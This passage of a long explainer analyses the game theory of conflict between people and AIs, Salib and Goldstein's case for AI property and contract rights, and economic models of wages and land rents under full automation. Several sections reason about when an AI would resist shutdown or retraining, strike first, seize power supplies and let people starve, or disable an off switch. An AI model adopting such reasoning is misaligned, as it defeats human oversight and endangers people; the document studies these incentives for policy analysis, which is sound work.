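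A much stronger side can also gain by settling. If the AI had a 99 per cent chance of winning the same war, it would expect to end up with about 79 per cent of the stock, so it would do better to accept 90 per cent without a fight. *Freeing Thucydides*, a forum essay about disarmament, argues similarly that even a state almost certain to win would prefer a settlement that reflects its advantage to a war. But people would expect less than 1 per cent from a war with the AI, so they would also do better to accept a settlement that left them 1 per cent. The model shows that both sides would prefer some deal to war, but it doesn't show that people could live on their share. The less a war would destroy, the less the AI would be willing to leave them. If a war destroyed only a thousandth of the stock, the AI would never leave people more than about 1.1 per cent.

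In *Rationalist explanations for war*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) used this reasoning to ask why wars happen. He showed that, under very broad conditions, there are settlements that rational states would all prefer to a risky and costly fight. He concluded that essentially two things could stop them from settling. As the forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* summarises them, states may have private information about their strength and resolve and a reason to misrepresent it, or they may be unable to commit to the deal.

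Private information could prevent a settlement between people and an AI. Suppose the AI knows it has a 90 per cent chance of winning a war, but people think the odds are even. If a war would destroy a fifth of the resources, the AI expects to get 72 per cent of the original total by fighting. People expect to get 40 per cent, so they won't offer more than 60, and the two sides go to war. The AI could tell people how strong it is, but a weaker AI would make the same claim to get a better deal. The AI could prove its strength by revealing a flaw in the power grid's software, but then people would fix the flaw.

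Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), expects such misjudgements to be especially likely between people and AIs because AI capabilities are hard to measure, nobody has fought such a war before, and the two sides may draw different conclusions from the same facts. He recommends investing more in measuring AI capabilities and designing AIs that analyse information much as people do.

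### An AI that grows stronger every year

The other problem is that a promise made today may not hold once the balance of power has changed, and better information wouldn't solve this. Suppose that the world's resources yield 100 a year, and that both sides value each year's yield at 0.9 times the previous year's. The whole future is worth 1,000 today. A war would permanently destroy a fifth of the yield, and the winner would get the rest. The AI would have a 10 per cent chance of winning a war fought this year, and that chance would rise by 10 percentage points a year until it reached 100 per cent in nine years.

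If people attack now, they have a 90 per cent chance of getting 800, which is worth 720 to them. If they wait, in nine years the AI will be able to take 80 a year by force, so it won't accept less. The yield from that year onwards is worth 387 today, and the AI's 80 per cent of it is worth 310. Even if the AI asks for nothing until then, people can expect at most 690 from waiting, so they attack now.

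The AI would be willing to promise to take less later, because a war now is worth only 80 to it. But once it was certain to win a war, nothing would make it keep the promise. An AI that foresaw this would have a reason to attack before people did.

If the AI's chance of winning rose by five percentage points a year instead of ten, people could expect up to about 828 from waiting, and the two sides could make a deal that both preferred to war. Powell (2006) concluded that large, rapid shifts in power explain several kinds of failed bargain: preventive wars like the one in the example, pre-emptive attacks by states that would gain by striking first, and fights over things that would strengthen whoever held them in later bargaining, such as the Golan Heights in 1967.

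Computing power is like the Golan Heights in this respect, since an AI that accepts chips as payment may be stronger at the next negotiation. In the podcast episode *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, Filan (2025) asked Salib whether an AI given chips in return for treating a mole on Filan's back might use the time before treating it to get better at making war. Salib said Filan should be "medium worried".

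Goldstein proposes capping increases in AI capabilities, which would make the shifts in power smaller. Unlike a state, an AI might also be able to rewrite its own goals so that it cared about what people wanted. Its stronger future self would then want to keep the promise. Even an AI that cared only about paperclips might gain by doing this if people would otherwise switch it off. But people would need a way to check that it had really changed its goals and wouldn't change them back.

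Goldstein thinks a war between humans and AIs would be hard to limit. Human enemies have sometimes spared each other's cities or kept the fighting within a border, because each side could see that the other had something similar to protect. AIs may have no cities, civilians or territory, in which case the two sides would have no obvious place to stop.

### The game under present law

Salib and Goldstein ask what the law could do about this. They consider moderately powerful AIs that people can't be sure of controlling and that can't be sure of defeating people. These AIs can anticipate what others will do, and their goals only partly match people's.

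At present an AI is its maker's property. A company whose AI shares 40 per cent of its goals would do better with one that shares 80 per cent, so it has a strong incentive to switch off or retrain its current AI. The AI would then achieve little or nothing of what it wanted, so it has a strong incentive to resist. If it resisted, the police and the courts would support the company. The company would benefit from replacing the AI, but everybody would face the danger of retaliation.

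Salib and Goldstein represent this with the payoffs below. The AI's payoff comes first in each pair, and only each side's ranking of the outcomes matters.

| | People attack | People ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI ignores people** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking back and nothing by ignoring them. If people ignore it, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. So it does better by attacking in either case, and so do people. In this prisoner's dilemma, both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if they ignored each other.

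Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects people to harm it as much as they can. Sanctions could restrain the AI in Thompson's model only because it had something to lose.

Giving AIs a right not to be deleted or retrained might help, but Salib and Goldstein think it would be fragile. In their example, the right leads people to exploit the AI without destroying it. The AI gets 1,500 by obeying, which is more than the 1,000 it would get by rebelling, and people get 3,500. But if attacking a peaceful opponent brought 3,999 instead of 5,000, people would have to leave the AI more than 1,000 to keep the peace, and they would have to keep more than 3,000 themselves to prefer exploiting the AI to ignoring it. Together, these amounts exceed 3,999. Every improvement in the AI's treatment also comes out of people's share, so they would be tempted to withdraw the right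 later, and the AI would know it.

Whether the situation is a prisoner's dilemma depends on the payoffs. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that each side might instead attack only if it feared the other was about to. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest case to solve.

### One large gamble or many small trades

Salib and Goldstein's solution comes from ordinary commerce, which has the same structure on a small scale. A buyer who has received the goods does better by not paying, and a seller who has been paid does better by not delivering. If neither expects the other to keep the deal, they don't trade. A contract changes this because the cheated party can sue. In their example, honest trade brings 3, while cheating an honest partner brings 5 without a contract and 2 with one.

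People and AIs couldn't rely on a contract not to destroy each other, because after a breach there might be no courts left to enforce it. But a court could enforce a contract in which people gave an AI computing time and the AI designed a vaccine. So Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue people who damage them. Without property rights, an AI's owner could confiscate whatever it earned. If the AI couldn't sue, people could damage it without being held liable, so their offers would resemble threats. They compare an AI without these rights to merchants accused by the Portuguese Inquisition, which seized their assets. Foreigners became reluctant to do business with Portuguese traders because nobody could recover a loan from a merchant in prison.

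Filan asked whether reputation would be enough to enforce agreements, since he rarely sues anyone and most companies deliver what he pays for. Salib replied that reputation works best in small communities where the same people deal with one another repeatedly. Trade between strangers needs legal backing. At present, any money in an AI's digital wallet belongs to the company that owns the AI.

With these rights, the two sides can trade repeatedly. Each gets 3 from every completed trade, while attacking a peaceful opponent brings 5,000 once and ends the game. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned more than 5,000, so both do best by continuing to trade.

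That result assumes that a payoff in the distant future counts as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that without this assumption, the two sides would generally just need more trades. But discounting future payoffs also limits the total value of any number of trades. With a discount factor of δ per trade, endless trade is worth 3/(1 − δ), which reaches 5,000 only if δ is at least 0.9994. If δ is 0.99, endless trade is worth 300. The 0.9994 threshold is easier to meet when the two sides trade more often. Next year's payoffs must count for at least 80 per cent as much as this year's if they trade daily, and at least 97 per cent if they trade weekly.

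A more serious problem is that the winner's 5,000 doesn't grow. An AI that seized people's farms and power stations could keep using them. If these assets brought it 3 per round without any people, it would get as much per round as it did by trading, plus the 5,000. Repetition alone therefore doesn't favour trade, just as patience alone didn't protect people from a ruler that could use their land more productively itself.

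Salib answered in the interview that the United States could easily seize Guatemala's natural resources but prefers to buy Guatemalan coffee, because even an easy war costs something and the trade can continue. The example would be better evidence about AI if Americans had machines that could grow the coffee on the same land for less than Guatemalans charge.

The article also cites evidence that trade reduces violence. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had traded for centuries have had less religious conflict, and a randomised trial found that Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These results are encouraging, but they concern human groups that depended on each other and had broadly similar abilities, whereas an indifferent superintelligence would not depend on humans or have abilities similar to theirs.

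Even in the best version of the game, peace isn't certain. If one side expects the other to attack, it does better to attack too. Salib and Goldstein think the law can help by showing each side what the other intends. They would grant the rights early, while AIs are still weak enough for people to exploit, because giving up that opportunity would show that people meant to cooperate.

### What people could sell once AI can do everything

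Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal fails if people run out of things to sell. AIs might buy resources from people at first, because a war would damage those resources, but they would lose that reason to trade once they had bought what they wanted. The proposal would therefore work in the long run only if people's labor stayed valuable.

One argument is that comparative advantage could keep trade with people valuable even if AIs did everything better. For example, an AI that wants to find as many prime numbers as possible could pay people to look after its servers so that it can spend its computing time on primes. There are infinitely many primes, so it would always have a use for more computing time. AIs can copy themselves, so they won't run short of working hours as a human professional does, but each copy needs chips and electricity, so their computing time is still limited.

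The outcome therefore depends on which resource the AI is short of. People don't need AI chips to stay alive, so an AI short of chips could pay them in food, energy or vaccine formulas that it could easily spare. But people need energy to live, and an AI short of it would do the maintenance itself, since it would use less energy than they would. Salib and Goldstein say such an AI would have a strong incentive to seize the power supply and let people starve.

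They suggest that a powerful AI might escape an energy shortage by inventing working fusion reactors, and then be short of chips again. But an AI can make more chips if it has enough energy, metal and factories. It would stay short of chips only while something else held up production, such as the time needed to build factories. Reactors and factories would also compete with people for land.

Salib and Goldstein also claim that, in general, the more powerful an AI is, the more it gains by handing its lesser tasks to people. This depends on which of the AI's abilities improve. Suppose that cleaning a server rack would take one chip ten hours, and that the chip could find one prime an hour. Then a human cleaner is worth up to ten primes. If the AI becomes ten times better at finding primes but no better at cleaning, the cleaner is worth up to 100. If it becomes ten times better at both, cleaning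 takes one hour, in which the chip could find ten primes. The cleaner is still worth at most ten, but the AI now finds ten times as many primes, so losing the cleaner matters less to it.

Salib agreed with Filan that trade could also fail because jobs were too hard to explain or wages were too low to live on.

If both sides knew that trade would stop being worthwhile on a particular date in the near future, they would expect to fight then, so each would have a reason to strike earlier and trade might never begin. Salib accepts this, and his scheme needs both sides to think that trade might continue indefinitely. Filan therefore suggested that people shouldn't investigate whether it would, or at least shouldn't tell the AI what they found. Salib thought it would be better on balance to know, because people could use the knowledge to shape what happened.

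### If AIs come to own nearly everything

A more general argument for peace is that an AI can get most of what it wants by lawful means. An AI that wanted paperclips could take a job and buy them with its wages, which would be extremely high if it were extremely capable. A takeover could fail, and each ally the AI recruited could expose the plot sooner. People would start with most of the world's capital and could live off it, as retired people do. On this view, people could live safely with an AI that didn't share their goals.

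The obvious objection is that AIs would end up owning nearly everything. In the break-even formula, however, owning more also gives an AI less reason to attack. An AI that lawfully owns 90 per cent of the world's resources, and would lose it all in a failed attack, needs a 90 per cent chance of success to make attacking worthwhile, even if the war destroys nothing. If the war would destroy more than a tenth of the resources, even certain victory would leave the AI with less than it already had, so it wouldn't attack.

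However, wealth also makes an AI more likely to win. An AI that owned 90 per cent of everything and had a 99 per cent chance of winning a war would attack if the war destroyed only 5 per cent. As people's share shrank, less damage would be enough to make a war pointless, but taking what they had left would also require less effort. By then, people's safety would depend on how much the AI expected to lose by robbing them, not on how much it gained by trading with them.

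Salib and Goldstein take seriously a similar worry, that an AI could use its earnings to buy weapons or make itself more intelligent until it no longer needed to cooperate. They point out that once an AI has something to lose, the law can also impose duties on it. The law could forbid AIs to improve their own abilities without human oversight, require them to disclose what they use their computing power for, and fine them according to how much a violation would help them escape control. Salib suggested in the interview that the first AI to receive rights might have to accept rules that slowed further AI progress.

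They would also refuse AIs some rights that people have. If an AI had a right to copy itself, its copies could soon outnumber people. An AI with a broad right to privacy could build up its strength unseen, which would raise the risk of the kind of misjudgement that Fearon described.

Courts could enforce these duties only while people, or AIs on their side, were strong enough to back the courts. Salib and Goldstein therefore suggest keeping war damaging for AIs as well. People could build an imperfect off switch, or a device that would cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency, which would hurt AIs much more than people. Suppose an AI gets 10 by cooperating, 100 by winning a war and nothing by losing one. If the device would halve the value of victory, the chance of winning at which the AI would do equally well by fighting or cooperating rises from 10 to 20 per cent. But an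 AI might find a way to disable the device before attacking.

Salib and Goldstein conclude that rights would probably reduce the danger overall. In their model, an AI of moderate power without rights will almost certainly come into conflict with people, so the worst that rights can do is delay the conflict until the AI is stronger and the war deadlier. That near-certainty comes from the payoffs in the table. If an AI without rights had only a small chance of attacking, and people could probably defeat it, giving it rights that made it richer might not be worth the risk.

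AIs could also make contracts with one another that leave people out. Like Hanson, those who expect AIs to accumulate wealth lawfully reply that AIs would rely on the same property laws as people. They add that newer AIs will make today's AIs obsolete, so each AI has a reason to oppose robbing the weak. But AIs could agree not to rob obsolete AIs and still leave people unprotected. Their rule would protect people only if violating people's property rights made AIs doubt that their own were safe.

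Salib and Goldstein's game can't settle this, because it treats all AIs as a single player. They think treating them as one player may be realistic for the first advanced AI, whose copies might share the same goals. They warn that if AIs could easily coordinate with many copies of themselves, private rights might no longer give the AIs a reason to stay peaceful.

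## Wages and land prices when property rights hold

If courts can still enforce every contract, and nobody, human or AI, takes anything without paying for it, people keep their land and savings and can sell their work to anyone who wants it. How well they live then depends on what their work and property are worth once AI can do every job. In some economic growth models of this situation, wages rise forever, and in others they fall below the subsistence wage, the lowest wage on which a person can stay alive.

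### Limited computing power

In *Plentiful, High Paying Jobs in the Age of AI*, Noah Smith is hopeful about human work because AI runs on computing power (compute), and the world will always have a limited amount of it.

In his example, an AI using a certain amount of compute could provide $1,000 worth of care in an hour-long medical appointment, while a human doctor could provide $200 worth. The same compute could do $2,000 worth of electrical engineering. Moving the AI from engineering to medicine would lose $2,000 to gain $1,000, so the human doctor sees the patient even though the AI would provide care worth five times as much.

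This works only while compute is scarce enough. The AI would provide $800 more care an hour than the doctor does. If she has no other work, it pays to keep the AI in engineering as long as its engineering is worth more than $800 an hour. If there were so much compute that another hour of AI engineering added only $500, the AI would take over her appointments too. Some readers expect compute to become very cheap. Smith replies that more AI also makes society richer, and that people will spend the new wealth on something. He thinks this will keep raising the value of AI's best uses without limit.

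AI's effect on wages may depend on how easily people can find new work for it. Garicano (2025), in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, compares the amount of compute with the number of problems worth solving. If AI can work without human help and there is more than enough compute to solve every problem, the price of compute falls to zero. Everyone who knows less than the AI loses their job, and the income goes to whoever owns the problems. Firms can create more problems for AI to solve, but they have to specify each task, supply the data and check the result. Suppose each problem is worth £1 and AI solves nine in ten. If preparing a problem costs 30p, firms keep preparing them until compute is scarce again and earns 60p a problem. If it costs 95p, they stop, because a problem brings in only 90p on average.

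Smith's argument also depends on the limit constraining AI and not people. Like Salib and Goldstein, he thinks a shortage of compute would favour human workers, but a shortage of energy could ruin them. If AI's owners could always turn more energy into more AI, they might bid up the price of energy until other people couldn't afford fuel or food.

Lawful buyers have left other people short of necessities before. Smith notes that agribusiness uses most of the Colorado River's water, which sometimes leaves nearby households short, and that growing cash crops probably worsened a famine that killed millions of people in India in the late 1800s. He doubts that energy will be the main limit on AI, because the cost of building a chip factory has doubled about every four years while energy prices have hardly changed. But when he reposted the essay two years later, he wrote that the real economic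 danger was that AI would use up the land and energy people need, and he called for laws to limit data centres. So the protection he describes may depend on a government willing and able to impose the limit.

### A wage equal to the cost of replacing the worker

Restrepo makes less hopeful assumptions about compute. In his model, AI can do every kind of work given enough compute, and the supply of compute grows without end. He separates bottleneck work, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing (such as producing energy), from supplementary work, which doesn't (such as live entertainment). AI eventually does every kind of bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it too.

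This follows from his reply to Ricardo's principle. He argues that work left to people alone would become scarce as compute grew. If AI multiplied the output of factories by 100 and only people drove the lorries, goods would pile up at the factory gates until it became profitable to use AI for driving too. Specialisation can last only in supplementary work, because a shortage there doesn't hold up everything else.

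Once AI does some of every kind of bottleneck work, a person in one of those jobs adds as much as the compute that would replace them. If replacing a plumber for an hour would take 20 units of compute, and each unit could produce £2 worth of goods elsewhere, the plumber earns £40 an hour. People who do supplementary work that AI doesn't do earn less than the value of the compute that would replace them, since otherwise it would be profitable to automate their jobs as well.

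Smith expects the value of a unit of compute to keep rising, but in Restrepo's basic model it settles at a constant, so the plumber's wage stops growing while the economy keeps growing. If AI also does scientific research, better technology raises what each unit of compute can produce. Wages would then rise too under Restrepo's equations, though more slowly than output.

Either way, labour's share of national income goes to zero. To show how far it could fall, Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second, and that all the world's computers together can perform about 10²¹, equivalent to between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. In the long run, computers might perform 10⁵⁴. Even at the higher estimate for brains, eight billion people would then contribute less than one part in 10²⁶ of the total. But a shrinking share doesn't by itself mean lower pay.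 If a few billionaires move into a teacher's town, her share of the town's income falls to almost nothing, but her salary stays the same.

Restrepo also argues that average wages would be at least as high as before AI. If a thousand workers with a typical mix of skills moved to a zone without AI and worked as people used to, they would produce what such a group earned before. In a competitive economy, this move could not raise total output, so the workers must already add at least that much where they are, and their wages equal what they add.

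The argument applies to the average worker, not to every worker. A translator could earn less than before while a nurse earned more. Restrepo expects gradual change if compute is the main limit on automation. If software progress is the main limit, he expects sudden losses, because once AI learns to do workers' last remaining task, they have no other task to move to and lose the extra pay their scarce skill used to bring.

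It also assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. In practice, the people in the zone would have to outbid the AI economy for the fields and electricity they need. Restrepo acknowledges that the argument breaks down in that case. He thinks the effect on wages would be limited, partly because AI would help expand the supply of land and energy. He adds that even if wages fell, total income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still rise.

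A ceiling on compute restores some of the protection that Smith described. In *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), people keep some essential physical jobs if replacing all the workers in them would take more compute than the world will ever have. Moravec's paradox is that some tasks people find easy, such as walking over rough ground, take machines a great deal of computation. Better software could reduce that amount, however, and so remove the protection even if the ceiling stayed the same.

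### What a fixed amount of land does to wages

In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett (2025) starts from the observation that when more people work with the same tools and fields, each extra worker adds less. An AI that can do any job is in effect another worker. Wages needn't fall if investors build enough tools for each worker to have as many as before, but investment can't increase the supply of land, which makes land a fixed factor.

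Barnett represents this with a standard formula for output, in which L is labour, K is capital such as machines and buildings, W is land, and A is the level of technology:

Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ

The exponents add up to 1, so doubling all three inputs doubles output. Each exponent is also that input's share of income. Suppose labour's share is 0.6, capital's 0.3 and land's 0.1, and AI and investment multiply labour and capital by 1,000 while land and technology stay the same. The number of human workers hasn't changed, so only one worker in a thousand is now human.

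Output rises by a factor of 1,000 to the power 0.9, or about 501. That output is spread over 1,000 times as many workers, so each worker's wage falls to 0.501 of what it was. The amount of land is the same, so rent per hectare rises 501-fold. If total output started at 100, the income would divide like this:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wages of human workers | 60 | 30 |
| Wages earned by AI workers | 0 | 30,041 |
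| Income from capital | 30 | 15,036 |
| Rent from land | 10 | 5,012 |
| Total output | 100 | 50,119 |

Many people in rich countries could survive on half their wages if prices stayed the same, but land prices have risen so much that a worker's wage now rents only a thousandth as much land. Suppose she earned £30,000 a year when farmland rented for £300 a hectare, and that feeding her takes a fifth of a hectare. The land for her food used to cost £60 a year. It now costs about £30,000, twice her new wage of £15,000. Farmers would use more machinery to grow more on each hectare, which would reduce this cost, but they would have to grow her food on a quarter of the land to bring it down to half her wage.

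Better technology could make up for the shortage. In the example, wages would hold steady if A doubled while labour and capital grew 1,000-fold. At 1 per cent growth a year, A would double in about 70 years. Barnett thinks AI could speed up innovation enough to raise wages for many years, much as innovation outpaced population growth after the Industrial Revolution. He doesn't expect this to last, because productivity has physical limits. Growth of 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

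When innovation slows, wages can fall until they barely cover the upkeep of whichever worker needs least. In an economy of people, starvation sets a floor, because if wages drop too low, some workers die and the survivors' wages recover. An AI that needed less energy than a person to do the same work would keep working for wages below that floor.

Barnett guesses that human wages have about a 1 in 3 chance of crashing below subsistence within 20 years of his article, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100 years. These odds allow for laws that protect human workers, and for customers who prefer people or don't trust AI to manage things. They don't come from the formula, which has no dates. They also cover only wages, and Barnett is broadly optimistic about how people will live, because they could have dividends, welfare payments or charity.

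### How fast investment can keep up

Korinek and Suh reach a similar conclusion about land by a different route in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). In their model, work consists of many small tasks, and machines learn to do the ones that take the least computation first. Automating a task makes the economy more productive but pushes workers into the remaining tasks, which can lower wages. Investment raises wages again, because more machines make the remaining tasks more valuable. If hard tasks never run out and investment keeps pace with automation, wages can rise forever.

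If machines can do every task, a worker earns only what a machine doing the same work would earn. Korinek and Suh assume that when no input, such as land, is in fixed supply, a machine earns half its price each year, so someone whose job a £20,000 robot can do earns £10,000 a year. In their scenario where full automation takes 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before the 20 years are up, while the economy ends up growing by 18 per cent a year. Wages fall by nearly two-thirds from their starting level.

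Adding a fixed factor, such as land or minerals, that receives 10 per cent of income makes workers worse off. Its scarcity lowers the return on each new machine, and investors stop adding machines when the return only just covers wear and compensates them for delaying consumption. With Korinek and Suh's figures, that return is 14 per cent of the machine's price a year, so the £20,000 robot now implies an annual wage of £2,800. This happens even if some tasks always remain that only people can do. In their simulation of slow, steady automation, wages peak after about ten years, and after 25 years human labour is no longer scarcer than machines.

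Korinek and Suh get the opposite result if machines also automate research. Technology then improves so fast that wages rise without limit, even if AI does every job. They expect fixed factors to eventually hold back research as well as production, but they don't model both effects together. They and Barnett agree about the forces involved, but none of them shows how long wages would keep rising.

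### The assumptions that separate the forecasts

The economist Philip Trammell sorts the disagreement by how much output in a fully automated economy would rise if labour and capital both doubled, and by how closely machines can replace people. He argues that wages reliably fall only if output would less than double and machines are almost perfect substitutes for workers.

If doubling both inputs does double output, the arrival of robots is like population growth in which every newcomer brings their own tools. There is more of everything, and wages need not change. Trammell considers someone who asks why anyone would hire them when a robot can do the same work for a kilowatt-hour of electricity. In such an economy, the kilowatt-hour is expensive because it can produce many valuable things, so the person's wage stays the same.

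He also thinks the level to which wages collapse in Korinek and Suh's model is arbitrary. They make machines perfect substitutes for workers while holding another parameter of their formula fixed, and holding a different one fixed could give almost any wage. Trammell reports that Korinek agreed there was no particular reason for the choice. In one of Trammell's examples, wages rise if robots take a lot of capital to build compared with the tools that workers use. This undermines the two-thirds figure, but not the claim that a fixed factor causes a further loss.

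How far wages fall depends on land's share of income. Natural resources receive about 5 per cent of the world's income today, according to *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. If land's share in the example were 5 per cent instead of 10, the same thousandfold growth would cut wages by 29 per cent instead of 50. Barnett's formula keeps land's share constant however crowded the world becomes, but Trammell and Patel expect the share to stay low for a long time, then approach 100 per cent if solar panels and robot factories fill the world. Wages would then fall much further than the formula predicts.

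Wages can fall even with no shortage of land, because workers also need tools. Suppose investors can put money into a tractor for a farm worker or into a factory that needs no workers. The tractor has to earn as much as the factory, or nobody will buy it. In Trammell's model of this choice, if capital receives a third of the income in the sector that employs people, a fourfold rise in what a factory can produce without workers halves the wage. Workers end up with fewer tools, although the economy has far more of them. Technology that made workers more productive could reverse the fall.

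The blogger Maxwell Tabarrok is more hopeful. He points out that machines have taken over almost all the tasks people did in 1800, yet workers still receive 50 to 60 per cent of income. He also says that low-skilled workers' incomes rose as many millions of abler people joined their labour market. Both observations are good evidence that automating some jobs, or adding more people, doesn't have to lower wages. But machines have always needed people for some tasks, and the abler workers each needed about as much food as the workers they competed with.

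Research from 2026 supports Tabarrok for the near future. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that in the United States and eleven other industrial countries, labour's share of income is above the level that would maximise wages. Further automation should therefore raise wages while lowering the share. They attribute 16 per cent of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the falling share. Their proof assumes that doubling labour and capital doubles output, which would not hold if land were in short supply. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) extends this optimism to economies where very little human work remains. Labour income can survive there if investment, or technology that makes the remaining workers more productive, grows fast enough to offset the loss of tasks.

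People might also want some things because other people make them, such as concerts. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), also by Trammell, shows that even a mild preference for such things could keep labour's share of income high, because once everyone has a warehouse full of machine-made goods, another concert ticket is worth more than another warehouse. Trammell still expects the share to fall towards zero, because natural beaches will also be scarce and people have limited time to enjoy anything. He would pay not to watch most films, for example.

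There is less agreement about rents than the example suggests. In Barnett's formula, everything the economy makes uses land. But Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, treats land as something people enjoy for itself, such as a good location, and assumes that making automated goods doesn't use any. In one simple case, total rent equals the resources left after people pay for their automated goods. With 10 units of resources, rent is 6 if those goods take 4. Rent rises to 8 if automation makes the goods so cheap that they take only 2, but falls to 5 if people respond to the low prices by buying so much more that the goods take 5. The 500-fold rise therefore depends on AIs and their machines needing land themselves, as data centres, mines and solar panels do.

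These long-run models offer little guidance on the next few years. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) covers the period to 2030. In the mildest of its three scenarios, AI adds less than half a percentage point to economic growth and raises unemployment by a tenth of a point.

### Who owns the scarce land

If land does become scarce, its owners gain a lot as long as their property rights hold. Suppose that people own all the land in the example, while AIs own themselves and all the capital. People's wages fall from 60 to 30, but their rents rise from 10 to 5,012, so their total income is 72 times what it was. A hectare of the farmland that used to bring in £300 a year now brings in £150,000. This illustrates Restrepo's point that the sum of wages and income from other scarce resources would rise even if wages alone fell.

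An AI could save the same £150,000 a year by taking the hectare instead of renting it. In the earlier rule for when an AI would spare someone, this is R, the value of what the AI could make from the resources her life uses up. R has risen 500-fold, while the owner's work is worth half as much. A fine or a fight that was enough to deter an AI from taking the land when it rented for £300 a hectare would no longer be enough. The owner could spend part of her rent on lawyers and guards, but the best of them would be AIs, and they would have to prefer her wages to a share of her land.

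If people's property rights hold, scarcity makes them richer than selling their labour ever could. But scarcity also gives the stronger side its best reason to break those rights. Barnett himself warns that people might lose their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution. He thinks this would be especially serious because they might no longer be able to support themselves by working.

People who own nothing get none of the rent, even if everyone's property rights hold. The worker in the example earns £15,000 and needs £30,000 for the land that feeds her, so she could starve without anyone stealing from her or breaking a contract. More generally, in Song's model, how much of the land a person gets to use depends on her share of purchasing power and how much of it she owns, so someone with neither gets none.

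Trammell and Patel report that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and that 42 per cent own no shares. The poorest half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in property, mostly their own homes, but most of a cheap house's value comes from the building and from being near other people. The price of a typical American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana, which might be a better investment if solar farms and robot factories needed the space. A country's resources would not necessarily enrich its people either, because foreigners can own them, as they do about half of South Africa's.

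A government could tax land and share out the proceeds. Landlords can't move land abroad to avoid the tax, and the tax doesn't reduce the amount of land. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) adds that AI needs land and energy, and that officials can measure both easily. Trammell and Patel object that such a tax can't raise more than natural resources' share of income, which is too little to stop the owners of capital from becoming far richer than everyone else.

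Keeping people alive takes less redistribution than keeping them equal. However high rents go, an equal share of all the rent pays for an equal share of all the land. If feeding someone takes less land than that, a land tax would cover it. In the example, rent would be 50 times everything the economy produced before AI. Even if rent stayed at today's 5 per cent of output, it would be a large sum in an economy that had grown so much.

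But somebody has to collect the tax, and workers who are no longer needed can't press for it by going on strike. Trammell and Patel note that a state with an obedient robot army could put down a revolt without popular support. They think democracy could still survive, since people might keep political power by means other than their usefulness at work. Smith also expects that most governments would step in before their citizens starved. That is reasonable for governments that answer to voters, but it offers little to people living under a state that gets its revenue from AIs and doesn't need any from them.

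## Whether voluntary trade can still narrow the weaker side's options

Joe, from the first section's example, could sell his workbench at a good price and be richer that year but unable to make anything. Sales like his can also affect people who take no part in them. If all the fishermen in a village sell their boats and the harbour closes, their children can't fish there either. The growth models in the previous section track incomes, so they don't measure losses like these. Testing whether trade leaves the weaker side with at least as many options as before requires a way to measure options.

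### Two measures

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, ask whether it is better to own a corkscrew. Most people would say yes even if they had no wine to open, because owning one prepares them for more situations. Empowerment, a measure that Klyubin and colleagues proposed in 2005, puts a number on this. For a single step, *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the formula as

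E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s)

Here s is the agent's present situation, A is its action and S′ is the situation that follows. I is the mutual information, the number of bits of information the action gives about S′. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions.

If each action always has the same result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of situations the agent can reach. Someone in a hall with four unlocked doors to different rooms has two bits of empowerment, and someone in a locked cell has none. A working light switch gives one bit. A switch that did the opposite of what you wanted 11 per cent of the time would give half a bit, and one that worked at random would give none.

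Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, use a measure that refers to goals. They call it POWER, in capitals, and define it as the average, over many possible goals, of how well an agent could do from where it is:

POWER(s) = (1 − δ)/δ × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

For each goal, R(s) is the reward for being in situation s, and V(s) is the largest total reward the agent could collect from there, with later rewards shrunk by the discount factor δ. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over where it starts. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step.

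Suppose each room in a building has a random score between 0 and 1 for how well it suits a person's goal. Someone who can never leave one room has a POWER of 1/2, the average score. Someone who can stay in the better of two rooms has 2/3. With n rooms to choose from, POWER is n/(n + 1), so each extra room adds less than the one before.

Empowerment and POWER can give different results. Suppose one worker can take either of two jobs this year and live in either of two cities next year, while another worker's choice of job determines the city. Both can reach two situations this year and two next year, so their empowerment is the same over either period. But the first worker has four combinations of job and city, while the second has two. Turner and colleagues show that POWER is higher in the first case.

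Both measures can also overstate what a person is able to do. Turner and colleagues point out that you could choose the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say you have the power to win. They therefore offer a second version of POWER, based on the best plan the agent knows about. This matters for people dealing with a superintelligence, who may hold rights under contracts too complicated for them to use.

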